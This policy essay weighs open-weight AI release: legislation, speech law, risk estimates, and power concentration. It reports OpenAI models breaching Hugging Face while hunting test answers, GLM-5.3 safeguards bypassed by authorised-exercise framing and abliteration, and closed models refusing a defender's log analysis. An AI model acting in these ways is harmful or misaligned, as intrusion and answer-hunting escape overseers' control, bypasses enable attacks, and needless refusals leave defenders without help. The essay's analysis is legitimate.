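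According to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), the department would have to identify barriers to the adoption of American open models, work with companies and start-ups to remove them, and develop policies that help these models compete. It would also have to assess the risks of models from foreign adversaries, including threats to personal data, censorship, weak safeguards and help with biological or nuclear weapons. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes the aim as promoting American models while publicising the risks of Chinese ones.

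The bill would affect later restrictions indirectly. It would not give anyone a right to publish weights, so a restriction could pass without its repeal. But it would require the Commerce Department to promote American open models, which might make the department's officials slower to propose limits on them. The department contains BIS, which could restrict open weights, and CAISI, which tests them. The bill's required risk assessments cover foreign models, although an American open model of equal ability could help an attacker just as much.

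The Manhattan Institute would go beyond encouraging open release and make it a condition of legal protection. American laboratories have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, which would let competitors cooperate against security threats such as theft and distillation without breaking competition law. Under the institute's proposal, laboratories would receive this protection only if they released independently evaluated open models on a schedule.

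An American developer can currently publish one model and keep the next. The institute sees this as a main reason other companies build on Chinese models, since they cannot plan around American releases that may never come. Under its proposal, a laboratory that stopped publishing would presumably lose its protection and have to stop cooperating with rivals, possibly just as models became more dangerous and cooperation more valuable.

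The independent evaluation is the proposal's safeguard against this kind of lock-in. It would let a laboratory hold back a dangerous model without breaking its promise, but only if the laboratory kept the safe harbour when a model failed. Companies waiting for the next release would also put pressure on the evaluators. The institute admits that suitable models may be hard to find, because they must be strong enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the laboratories' intellectual property.

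The federal government must already share some of its own software. Mint's article recounts how an Obama administration policy of sharing agencies' code became law within about a decade, through the SHARE IT Act of December 2024. In January 2026 the General Services Administration, which manages much of the government's purchasing, began requiring its new custom code to be developed in public from the first day. These rules concern ordinary software, but the article's authors want agencies to release their AI tools under open licences too.

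### Whether publishing weights is speech

An American law restricting the publication of weights would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In October 2026, Vagle wrote in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it was still unclear whether weights are speech at all. The answer affects which test courts apply. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that a law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. A law that regulates conduct and only incidentally limits expression faces an easier test.

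Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues that the weights of language models are speech because people wrote the training data and developers make editorial judgements in choosing what to include. A model trained only on transcripts from Fox News, for example, would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC's. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court treated a curated collection of other people's speech as expression, even when algorithms do the curating. Paradis sees no principled reason to treat a developer's curation differently.

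*AI + 1A* (Bartholdi, 2026) also relies on *Moody* and adds a second argument, that the public has a right to receive information whatever its source. This argument doesn't require weights to express anything. The right protects people who want to use a model, but many of them can do so through a closed service without having the weights.

*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) takes the opposing view that weights mainly instruct a machine. Programmers read one another's source code and learn ideas from it, but even an expert cannot read billions of numbers that way. Rozenshtein borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example of a padlock, which isn't speech even though taking it apart may be the best way to learn how it works.

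Paradis replies that people cannot read the marks on a CD either, and the law still protects the music. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a CD reproduces a song that someone chose to record, whereas a language model can produce any number of texts that contradict one another. Paradis accepts this difference but finds nothing in existing law that makes it decisive. For example, the courts have protected instrumental music without requiring it to convey a clear message.

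The two sides are closer on some points. Rozenshtein accepts that a restriction could violate users' rights if it prevented them from running a model, and that someone might publish weights as a political protest. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* also accepts that some laws on AI systems or their weights would be unconstitutional. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) goes further, arguing that weights should receive no First Amendment protection. Paradis, for his part, notes that national security laws have sometimes survived strict scrutiny.

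Courts have ruled on related questions. In cases about export controls on encryption, appeals courts have held that source code can be speech, though the court withdrew the best-known ruling, so it has no legal force. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for decoding DVDs was partly speech but still upheld an order against distributing it. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a lawsuit over a user's suicide proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

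None of these rulings settles the legal status of model weights, and some people want a test case. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* reports that after the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the AI Action Plan, asked which facts would best show that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression.

Even if courts treated weights as protected speech, some restrictions would be easier to defend than others. A ban on all models above a certain size would also cover harmless ones, so a judge might not consider it narrowly tailored. A threshold based on a model's measured ability to help with biological weapons would fit the danger better. Licensing would face a further objection, because American courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people ask permission before they speak. When states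 censored films, the Supreme Court required fast decisions and prompt review by a judge. Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights, whether or not courts decide that weights are speech.

A broad ruling in favour of publication would be the most durable form of legal lock-in in the United States, because neither Congress nor an agency could repeal it. The norm of open release might make such a ruling more likely. The withdrawn encryption ruling relied partly on the fact that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. If AI researchers routinely exchange weights in their scientific work, lawyers can present this as evidence that weights communicate something. Rozenshtein's objection would remain, because the researchers learn by running and analysing the weights rather than reading them.

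### How an exemption changes what developers publish

A legal exemption can also lead developers to publish models they would otherwise have kept closed. Qiu and colleagues study this with a mathematical model of a developer and a specialist company that adapts the developer's AI model to a particular use.

A regulator first sets the threshold θ, from 0 (closed) to 1 (completely open), that a model must meet to qualify for an exemption. A developer whose model falls below θ pays a penalty p, the cost of complying with the rules for closed models. The developer then chooses how open to make the model, and the specialist decides how much to invest in improving it. A more open model is cheaper to improve, but the developer can charge less for it. Openness also improves the developer's reputation and saves it the cost of running the model for others.

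Let α be the model's ability, δ the share of revenue the developer would keep from a closed model, ε the reputation it gains from an open one, and c the cost of running the model, with the last two measured per unit of ability. If the specialist's improvements are small enough to ignore, the developer prefers to meet the threshold when

p > θα(1 + δ − ε − c).

The 1 in this formula is the cost of documenting and releasing the model. The penalty must be larger if the regulator demands more openness or the model is more capable.

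If α = 1, δ = 0.5, and ε and c are both 0.1, the developer would make a profit of 0.4 from a closed model before any penalty.

| Openness the regulator requires | Penalty needed to change the developer's choice | Developer's profit if it complies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | None is high enough | −0.25 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the developer would pay a small penalty rather than comply, and would withdraw the model if the penalty rose above 0.4. Qiu and colleagues call the first outcome a deadweight loss because the penalty costs the developer money without making the model more open.

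Every penalty and profit in the table is five times as large for a model five times as capable. A penalty of 0.2 would persuade the weaker model's developer to meet a threshold of 0.1, but persuading the stronger model's developer would take a penalty above 0.65. A uniform exemption therefore has the most effect on the openness of weaker models. Qiu and colleagues find that regulation of these models can leave both companies better off, because the specialist's improvements increase the revenue they share. With stronger models, openness can help the specialist only at the developer's expense.

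The EU's conditional relief for open models seems to matter less to frontier developers than to smaller ones. Above the systemic-risk threshold, open and closed models have the same duties, so open release brings no legal relief. Developers of these models decide whether to release them openly for commercial reasons, as OpenAI and Meta did when they closed their flagship models.

Qiu and colleagues assume that more openness is generally good and leave out the harm a dangerous model could do. They also measure openness on a continuous scale. This suits documentation and licences better than weights, which a developer either publishes or withholds. They model only one developer, so they don't account for pressure from competitors.

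They do recognise that a legal threshold might influence developers even if the penalty is tiny. Companies may treat the official definition of openness as a target, or try to meet it because they expect their rivals to. An exemption could thus strengthen the norm of open release, and the norm might survive the exemption's repeal.

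## The case that open models add little danger

The American officials who exempted open weights from export controls, and those who advised in 2024 against restricting them, relied on the judgement that open models had not yet made the world much more dangerous. This is also the best argument for open release. Its supporters need to show only that attackers could do nearly as much damage without open models, and that defenders, outside testers and safety researchers would lose more than attackers if weights stayed private. If they are right, it hardly matters whether openness is difficult to reverse, because a restriction would prevent very little harm.

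### Marginal risk

A language model that can describe a dangerous virus adds little danger if the same description is on Wikipedia. Kapoor and colleagues based a six-step method for assessing marginal risk on this point. They tried it on threats including the use of AI to search software automatically for security flaws.

1. Describe the threat, including who might carry it out and with what resources. Here the attackers range from lone hackers to states.
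2. Ask how large the risk would be without open models. It was already considerable, because an attacker needs only one flaw and a defender has to deal with all of them. Attackers also had free tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program odd inputs until something breaks.
3. Ask how well existing defences work. Companies arrange their defences in layers so that one flaw doesn't expose everything. They also search their own software for flaws and pay outsiders who report them.
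4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attacker who had used one successfully for this purpose. They also doubted that the developer of a closed model could reliably spot an attacker, since honest security testers make similar requests.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to any added risk. They can use AI too, and Google had already put a language model into a service that explains what malicious programs do.
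6. State the assumptions. The main one here is that defenders will keep better access to the best tools than attackers have, and will invest in using them.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded in February 2024 that the marginal risk from this threat was low. They reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. Open image generators can run on a phone, and people with no special skill were already using customised versions to make pictures of particular victims.

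Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete study may still be correct, so this result means the danger is unknown rather than small. They also acknowledged that the method does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover unforeseen dangers.

How much danger an open release adds depends heavily on what it is compared with. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained copies of it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that these copies were less capable than OpenAI's closed o3 model, and at most slightly better at biology than other open models. The comparison with other open models is reasonable for a single release, because people could already download those models.

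However, this comparison can hide a large increase in risk when it is repeated over many releases. Suppose each of ten releases makes a successful attack 10% more likely than it was before. Each developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but the total risk rises to about 2.6 times its original level (1.1<sup>10</sup>). Past openness therefore makes each new restriction look less worthwhile. A government writing a rule for a series of future models should compare releasing all of them with releasing none.

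### Tools for defenders

Supporters of open release say defenders need tools as good as the attackers' and often cannot get them from closed developers. Their best example is the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's data-processing system. An AI agent then stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters of machines over a weekend. It left a log of more than 17,000 events, which would normally take days to analyse.

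Commey recounts that closed models refused to analyse this log because their filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. The security team used GLM-5.2 instead and finished in hours, and the stolen credentials mentioned in the log never left the company.

The agent turned out to be running on closed models. On 21 July OpenAI said that several of its own models had carried out the intrusion (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing the models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for the answers (Fortune, 2026).

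Closed models did the damage and an open one helped to clean it up, which counts against the view that keeping weights private is enough to keep a model under control. But OpenAI could identify its own models as the cause, and OpenAI (2026) describes bringing in a security company and two AI safety organisations to help investigate. If a criminal had run the agent on downloaded weights, no developer could have done this.

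Hugging Face, which has an obvious interest in open models, advised companies to choose a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack. It did not conclude that closed developers should remove their safeguards. GLM-5.2 was good enough to use in this way, although it was several months behind the best closed models. The incident is therefore a strong argument against taking away existing open models, but a weaker one for releasing every successor that is more capable.

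AI also helps defenders find flaws before attackers do. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argued small security teams need such tools.

Closed models can do the same defensive work. In April, Anthropic gave selected defenders Claude Mythos Preview, which they used to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. They had about four months with the model before anyone could download a comparable one. But a small company or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may not be selected, and would then get no head start. Whether open release helps defenders on balance depends partly on how many people closed developers are willing to give access to.

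### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

Z.ai took some care in releasing GLM-5.3, holding back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But it had also trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. On CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly more than Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. It was much weaker at turning flaws into attacks, completing 130 attack-development tasks in a six-hour test, compared with 247 for Mythos 5.

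Anthropic published its own assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), on 29 September. The team ran automated tests and had security researchers work with the model, always on isolated systems. Kumari (2026) gives the main results in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

In tests on the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites, GLM-5.3 produced a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier, produced 56. On another set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded at four, while its predecessor, GLM-5.2, succeeded at none.

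The model found unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. This took a day and less than an hour of one researcher's attention. In a different experiment, a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, built an attack from two publicly known flaws in eight hours. It needed 20 minutes of a person's time and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

Fasano and colleagues then tested the safeguards. GLM-5.3 refused an openly malicious request, but when they presented it as an authorised security exercise, the model helped 64% of the time. A simple manipulation of its reasoning raised this to 92%. They also made a version with "abliteration", which alters a model's weights to suppress refusals. This version helped every time and kept about the same general scientific ability. Other people had published similar versions within days of the release. None of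 these methods worked on Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models, and nobody outside Anthropic can try abliteration on Claude, because they don't have the weights.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the report because it sells closed models, and companies that choose GLM-5.3 may stop paying for Claude. Ahmed (2026), in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, notes that Anthropic was also considering a stock market listing. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had warned in August about open models with strong hacking skills, and OpenAI sells closed models too. Supporters of open models also have commercial interests. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) presents Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, as the main advocate of more American open models, and Nvidia sells more chips when models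 are free.

Other organisations' findings support Anthropic's results on hacking ability. In an assessment published twelve days earlier, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking and put it about four months behind the American frontier. Epoch AI later found that the model could attack Firefox. The comparison of safeguards is easier to doubt, since Anthropic was testing its own product against a competitor's and had an interest in the result. But it would be surprising if GLM-5.3's refusals had held up, because CAISI had already warned that users who run GLM-5.2 themselves can get round its safeguards.

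Ahmed also pointed out that running GLM-5.3 takes a lot of computing power. This will stop some amateurs from running an altered copy of the full model at home. It is less of an obstacle for criminals who can rent machines. The $20 experiment needed no special hardware, because Z.ai's service did the computing.

The report undermines Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 conclusion about automated flaw-finding. They had assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, but after GLM-5.3 that advantage shrank to a few months. They had also doubted that closed developers could block attackers, yet Claude's safeguards stopped the methods that Fasano and colleagues tried. However, the fourth step requires evidence of added harm, and Anthropic showed what attackers could do with GLM-5.3 without giving evidence that any had done it.

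Supporters should therefore change their minds if investigators trace a series of successful attacks to downloaded models and find that closed services would have refused to help. Opponents should change theirs if GLM-5.3 circulates for a year or two without a noticeable rise in losses, while defenders use it to fix old flaws. Both kinds of evidence will be hard to get. When Hugging Face first described the intrusion, it could not tell whether the attacker was using a hosted model or an open one, and found out only because OpenAI came forward.

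### Outside scrutiny and safety research

Anyone can examine an open model without asking its developer. Kapoor and colleagues argue that outsiders, especially members of groups that a technology harms, have often noticed problems that its makers missed. For example, an American government body, a competitor and an independent research group all tested GLM-5.3, and Z.ai could not have stopped them or chosen which results they published.

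This scrutiny produced warnings but no fixes. Most users of open-source software install a fixed version because the flaw threatens them, but a weakness in a model's safeguards threatens other people, so those who exploit it won't update. Scrutiny of open models does more good before release. Developers can also arrange this for closed models, although they then decide who gets access.

The industry letter of July 2026 went further, claiming that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a company statement that the opposite was at least as likely. Both could be right, because researchers can learn a great deal from open weights about how safeguards work and fail, but may still be unable to attach a lasting safeguard to a model that others control.

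Open weights matter more clearly for research on how models work. Researchers need the weights, or very generous access from the developer, to study a model's internal activity or how further training changes its behaviour. They also can't repeat old experiments if a company has retired the model. Safety filters prevent some harmless research too. Kapoor and colleagues mention a project that simulated how people behave online, including abusive comments that most closed models would have suppressed.

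It is less clear that safety researchers need the largest open models. In 2025 a commenter on *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* found little sign that these researchers had used the full weights of DeepSeek's R1 or V3. Most worked with models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, which are cheaper and easier to run. Ryan Greenblatt, the safety researcher at Redwood Research who wrote the post, replied that people did use a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and would probably move to larger ones. He still thought there was a substantial chance that further open releases would make almost no difference to safety research. A rule that exempted small and medium-sized models would preserve most of this work.

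### Biological weapons

Software companies can often repair a flaw within days, but Amodei worries that biological attacks will be much harder to defend against. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with easily obtained materials. Developing, making and distributing a vaccine would take years even if everything went as well as it did in Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines. If he is right, giving attackers and defenders the same model at the same time would favour the attackers.

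The evidence in early 2024 was reassuring. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which people with access to a language model were not significantly better at finding information for a biological attack than people with only the internet. They added that information might not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also has to do difficult laboratory work.

By May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that its Claude Opus 4 model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make such weapons. Several models from other companies outscored expert virologists on a test of practical virology. But these results don't show that a beginner with a model could complete the laboratory work.

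Greenblatt estimated that if developers published the weights of models that could give amateurs this kind of help, about 100,000 people a year would die as a result on average, though he was very uncertain about the figure. Most years would bring no deaths from this cause. The average comes from a small chance of a catastrophe like COVID-19, which he said killed around 30 million people. He compared open release with a world in which only closed developers had such models and protected them well, so the estimate measures marginal risk.

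Greenblatt thought that open release would raise the chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". At exactly 0.1%, the expected deaths are 0.001 × 30 million, or 30,000. To reach 100,000, the added chance has to be about 0.33% a year, or the average pandemic has to be more than three times as deadly as COVID-19. Greenblatt did say that the very worst pandemics account for much of the danger, so his figures are compatible, but small changes in them matter a lot:

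| Added chance of a pandemic each year | Deaths in the pandemic | Expected deaths a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 30 million | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 30 million | 30,000 |
| 0.33% | 30 million | about 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 100 million | 100,000 |
| 1% | 30 million | 300,000 |

The added chance depends mainly on how many people would both want to cause a pandemic and be at least slightly competent. One commenter pointed out that terrorists have long had cheap ways to kill many people and have rarely used them. Greenblatt agreed that there are few such people but replied that a handful would be enough to justify such a low probability. He also feared that one widely reported attempt would inspire others, as mass shootings have in the United States.

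The number would fall if closed models proved easy to misuse, because open release would then add less. It would also fall if companies that make DNA to order checked their customers and orders properly. Greenblatt thought such checks could remove most of the risk from amateurs, though not from later models that could help design new weapons.

He estimated the expected damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubted that the ordinary benefits of publishing these models were worth as much. Even so, he advised people worried about AI catastrophe not to oppose such releases, because he thought open models help outside researchers study safety and make the public more aware of AI. He expected this to reduce the much larger danger of AI systems taking control from humans, which he gave a roughly 30% chance. Counting other causes too, he expected AI to kill perhaps 20% of all people on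 average.

On these numbers, open models would only have to help slightly to save more people than they kill. A hundred thousand people are 0.00125% of a world population of eight billion, so it would be enough for a year of open release to lower expected deaths from 20% of humanity to 19.998%.

But this conclusion depends on an effect too small for anyone to measure. If open models instead raised the danger of a takeover by an equally tiny amount, they would be harmful on both counts. Greenblatt acknowledged that they might speed up general AI progress, which he thought was probably bad. A commenter added that they could give nearly the best AI abilities to countries such as North Korea, which probably could not build a frontier model themselves. Greenblatt also wrote that the benefits of open models would shrink considerably if closed developers gave safety researchers better access, which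 they could do without publishing anything.

Greenblatt did not campaign for these releases either. He thought a company that published such a model without the approval of an impartial body would be acting aggressively and on its own authority. He chose not to oppose the releases partly because open models are popular with groups whose support matters, and he thought a fight with their advocates would be politically damaging. He also rejected opposing early releases to set a precedent for later ones. His case is some evidence that the popularity of openness discourages opposition, since it helped keep a person who expected 100,000 deaths a year from arguing for a restriction. But he thought the releases would probably do more good than harm, so he might have stayed out of the argument anyway.

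### Whether safeguards can survive modification

Much of this disagreement would disappear if developers could publish a model without its dangerous abilities. Training a model to refuse harmful requests leaves those abilities in place. After abliteration, GLM-5.3's refusal rate fell from more than 90% to about 2–3% on two of the three sets of harmful requests that Fasano and colleagues used.

A more promising method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats before training models of 6.9 billion parameters. The models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. They also resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text, roughly the length of 3,000 books, which is more than ten times as much as safeguards added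 after training could withstand.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a request. An attacker who already has the right documents would therefore get some help, although an amateur needs a model partly to find and understand those documents. It is also uncertain how well the method works on models hundreds of times larger, which may work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology.

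Greenblatt guessed that filtering might cut the risk from amateurs by a factor of two or three, lowering his estimate from 100,000 expected deaths a year to between 33,000 and 50,000. That would be a large improvement but would not solve the problem. He thought any company publishing models this capable should at least filter out virology data, test its models properly and press for better checks on DNA orders.

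Filtering will probably be less useful against hacking. A developer can leave most virology out of the training data and still sell a good programming assistant, but a model that can repair software already contains much of the knowledge an attacker needs. Amodei mentions another possibility, which he calls modular training. It aims to confine dangerous knowledge to a separate part of the model, which the developer can remove before publishing the rest.

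Researchers could test either method by giving skilled teams a filtered or modular model of frontier size and several months to restore the missing abilities. If the teams failed, or had to spend nearly as much as training a new model would cost, there would be little reason to restrict the release of such models on biological grounds. If a small team succeeded in a week, supporters could no longer expect these safeguards to make a dangerous model safe to release.

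## The case that restriction concentrates power and lasts

Some people would oppose restriction even if testers proved that a model was dangerous and that no safeguard could make its weights safe to publish. They object to a few companies and officials controlling the strongest AI, and they doubt that a restriction would ever end. Their argument mirrors the lock-in claim, because they also fear a choice that nobody can reverse.

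### Full models and narrow services

Jeremy Howard, a data scientist who co-founded the teaching group fast.ai, wrote *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) in response to a proposal to set safety standards, and perhaps require licences, for developers of the most capable models. He argued that such rules could do more damage than the dangers they were meant to prevent.

Howard compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, whose maker cannot guarantee that nobody will use it to do harm. A developer that has to guarantee safety can therefore offer the public only a narrow service, such as a chatbot with filters. Its own staff still have the full model. They can use it for anything, study its weights, train it further and use it to build the next one, so their lead grows. Howard thinks that if AI becomes very powerful, the groups that hold full models could become stronger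 than any state. He believes such large differences in power have usually led to violence or subjection.

He expects a scramble for access. Large companies and governments could spend about $100 million (in 2023) to train their own models. Others would get the weights through theft, bribery or blackmail. Ambitious people would look for jobs at the laboratories or on the board that granted licences, which might become the most powerful group in the world. Everyone else would have only the filtered service.

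Howard's two predictions are in tension. If outsiders can steal or train models as easily as he says, power won't stay with a few companies. He could reply that power would spread only to criminals, governments and the rich, while law-abiding people went without. But this depends on how well developers protect their weights, since better security would mean less theft and more concentration.

Howard also advised governments to wait and learn, citing an estimate that the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 was below 1%. Three years later, people could download a model that found unknown browser flaws and combined them into an attack within a day. This weakens the case for waiting but strengthens his main point, because more capable models give more power to whoever controls them.

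He would regulate how models are used instead of restricting the models themselves. People who did harm with AI would be liable for it, and anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it. Governments could also secure equipment such as DNA printers. These measures would help whether or not open weights were restricted, but liability applies only after the harm is done. Seger and colleagues point out that only regulation can enforce precautions before a model is released.

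### Restricting only the frontier

Most downloads of open models are of small ones, which a rule about frontier models would not affect. But Ben Brooks argues in AI Frontiers that if the best AI becomes essential for competitive work, owning the second best won't help much. In what he calls "digital feudalism", workers, small businesses and public agencies would have to rent the best AI from a few companies, as peasants once rented land.

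People who rent a model can't inspect it for hidden flaws, and they depend on its owner for privacy and for permission to adapt it. The owner, or its government, can also cut them off. After the US Commerce Department's order in June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models, the British government began to study what losing access to American AI would cost the country, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

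The harm a frontier restriction would do in this way depends on its form. Open models already trail closed ones by roughly three to eight months, and many businesses use them anyway. A fixed delay would lengthen this gap by a known amount, which would matter most to companies that compete on the quality of their AI. A fixed capability threshold could do much more damage, because open models would stop improving when they reached it while closed models continued to get better.

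Brooks would accept a rule requiring developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the results with government testers, and document their decision. He would allow a restriction only if good evidence showed an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures could not reduce. He and a supporter of mandatory testing would therefore disagree mainly about models whose test results were worrying but uncertain.

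### How far open release spreads power

Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 report on open-sourcing capable models, agrees there are very good reasons to spread power over AI but doubts that publishing weights does enough to achieve this. In an interview with the podcast host Filan (2023), she distinguished four things people mean by "democratising AI": letting more people use it, help develop it, share in its profits, or take part in decisions about it.

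Open release does most to widen participation in AI development, because outsiders can modify the model. It does least to widen participation in decisions about AI, because the developer alone decides to publish and everyone else lives with the consequences. Seger notes that a democratic process might conclude that some models are too dangerous to publish. The public would then have more say over AI, but fewer people could work on it.

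Publishing a model can even strengthen its developer. Seger and colleagues explain that outsiders improve the model for free, and the company can use their improvements in its own products. It can also hire people who already know its tools. In a later interview, Hear This Idea's *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI*, Seger suggested that a company might give away early versions to get people used to them and then charge for later ones. Meta's decision to close its flagship model is consistent with this but doesn't prove that Meta planned it.

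Model weights have some qualities of a public good. One person's copy leaves no less for anyone else, and it is hard to exclude people once the weights are public. Anthropic calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But running a model requires chips, which cannot serve everyone at once. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) therefore argues for public computing infrastructure and institutions to make open models widely usable. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) proposes a research commons with enough computing power to work at the frontier.

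Some researchers doubt that openness does much to spread power. A paper summarised by The Living Library found that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power in AI, and that companies often invoke openness in ways that increase it. Chatham House, by contrast, published the view that only wider access to AI can reduce this concentration. Even the Foundation for American Innovation, which is sympathetic to openness, published an appeal to supporters of open models to get beyond vague statements about decentralising power.

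OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta keep their best models closed even though American law already lets developers publish theirs, so defeating a restriction would not be enough to make those models open. But a restriction could still protect these companies from competitors that do publish. The investment firm a16z (Andreessen Horowitz) cites research suggesting that in 2025, switching from closed to open models would have cut average prices by more than 70% and saved customers $25 billion. The firm has a stake in the argument, but other studies have found similar price differences.

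Supervised access could preserve some of the benefits that a restriction takes away. Seger and colleagues suggest that developers let vetted researchers download the weights, with a hidden mark in each copy to trace leaks to their source. Developers could also offer a service that lets researchers fine-tune a model without holding a copy. Some models could benefit people who never use them. If a drug-discovery model might also design poisons, a laboratory could run it privately and share only the medicines.

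Supervised access supports research better than it protects researchers' independence. A developer might favour friendly researchers, or choose permissions that steer them away from awkward questions. Seger and colleagues would leave access decisions to a body that represents several interests, but this body could also refuse or withdraw access. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who advised the Biden White House, told Axios (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026) that losing all the Chinese models would be a big problem for research. Unlike supervised access, an existing copy of a model protects researchers against such a loss.

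### Who profits from restriction

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape regulation to suit themselves instead of the public. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

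Sacks renewed his criticism in August 2026. According to Kahn, he warned that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers and are known for long queues. Sacks argued that models would have to wait for approval while Chinese developers moved ahead. He said that Amodei considers frontier AI too powerful to distribute, while Sacks and his allies consider it too powerful to centralise.

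It is reasonable to suspect that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain an advantage. Axios notes that closed developers stand to benefit when governments scrutinise open models. Seger and colleagues, who favour some restrictions, acknowledge that companies could use safety in this way.

Restriction could concentrate power through fixed costs. Suppose a rule cost every developer $10 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, so it would pay about 0.015% of its revenue. Moonshot, with $300 million, would pay more than 3%. A rule that exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, as California's does for its heaviest duties, would remove Anthropic's advantage over Moonshot. Amodei says Anthropic favours such exemptions, as well as rules that apply only to cutting-edge models.

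But such an exemption would also cover Moonshot, so a government that does more to protect small competitors may miss a larger number of dangerous models. It could instead test every sufficiently capable model and pay for the tests itself.

Anthropic's motives are unclear from its policy positions. It opposed banning American companies from using Chinese open models, a ban Amodei said would protect American AI companies from competition. According to Axios, it also endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests every six months and let the state sue companies that didn't comply, while OpenAI endorsed a weaker version. But Anthropic also wants tighter controls on chip sales to China and on distillation, which would hold back its Chinese rivals. A company could support these controls because it sincerely worries about Chinese AI or because it wants an advantage.

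Supporters of openness have interests too. Gizmodo reports that Sacks and his venture capital firm claimed to have sold many of their AI investments but still faced questions about them. Brooks used to run public policy at Stability AI, the company behind the open image generator Stable Diffusion, according to AI Frontiers' *Ben Brooks*.

These people or their companies could profit from being right. That doesn't make them wrong, but it is a reason to seek independent evidence, such as CAISI's tests of GLM-5.3, which supported Anthropic's warning about the model's hacking ability. It is also a reason to study how a rule would work in practice, because an established company might help write the tests, see a rival's unpublished model or benefit from a long queue for approval. Independent testers, short deadlines and a right of appeal would reduce these advantages, regardless of who had asked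 for the rule.

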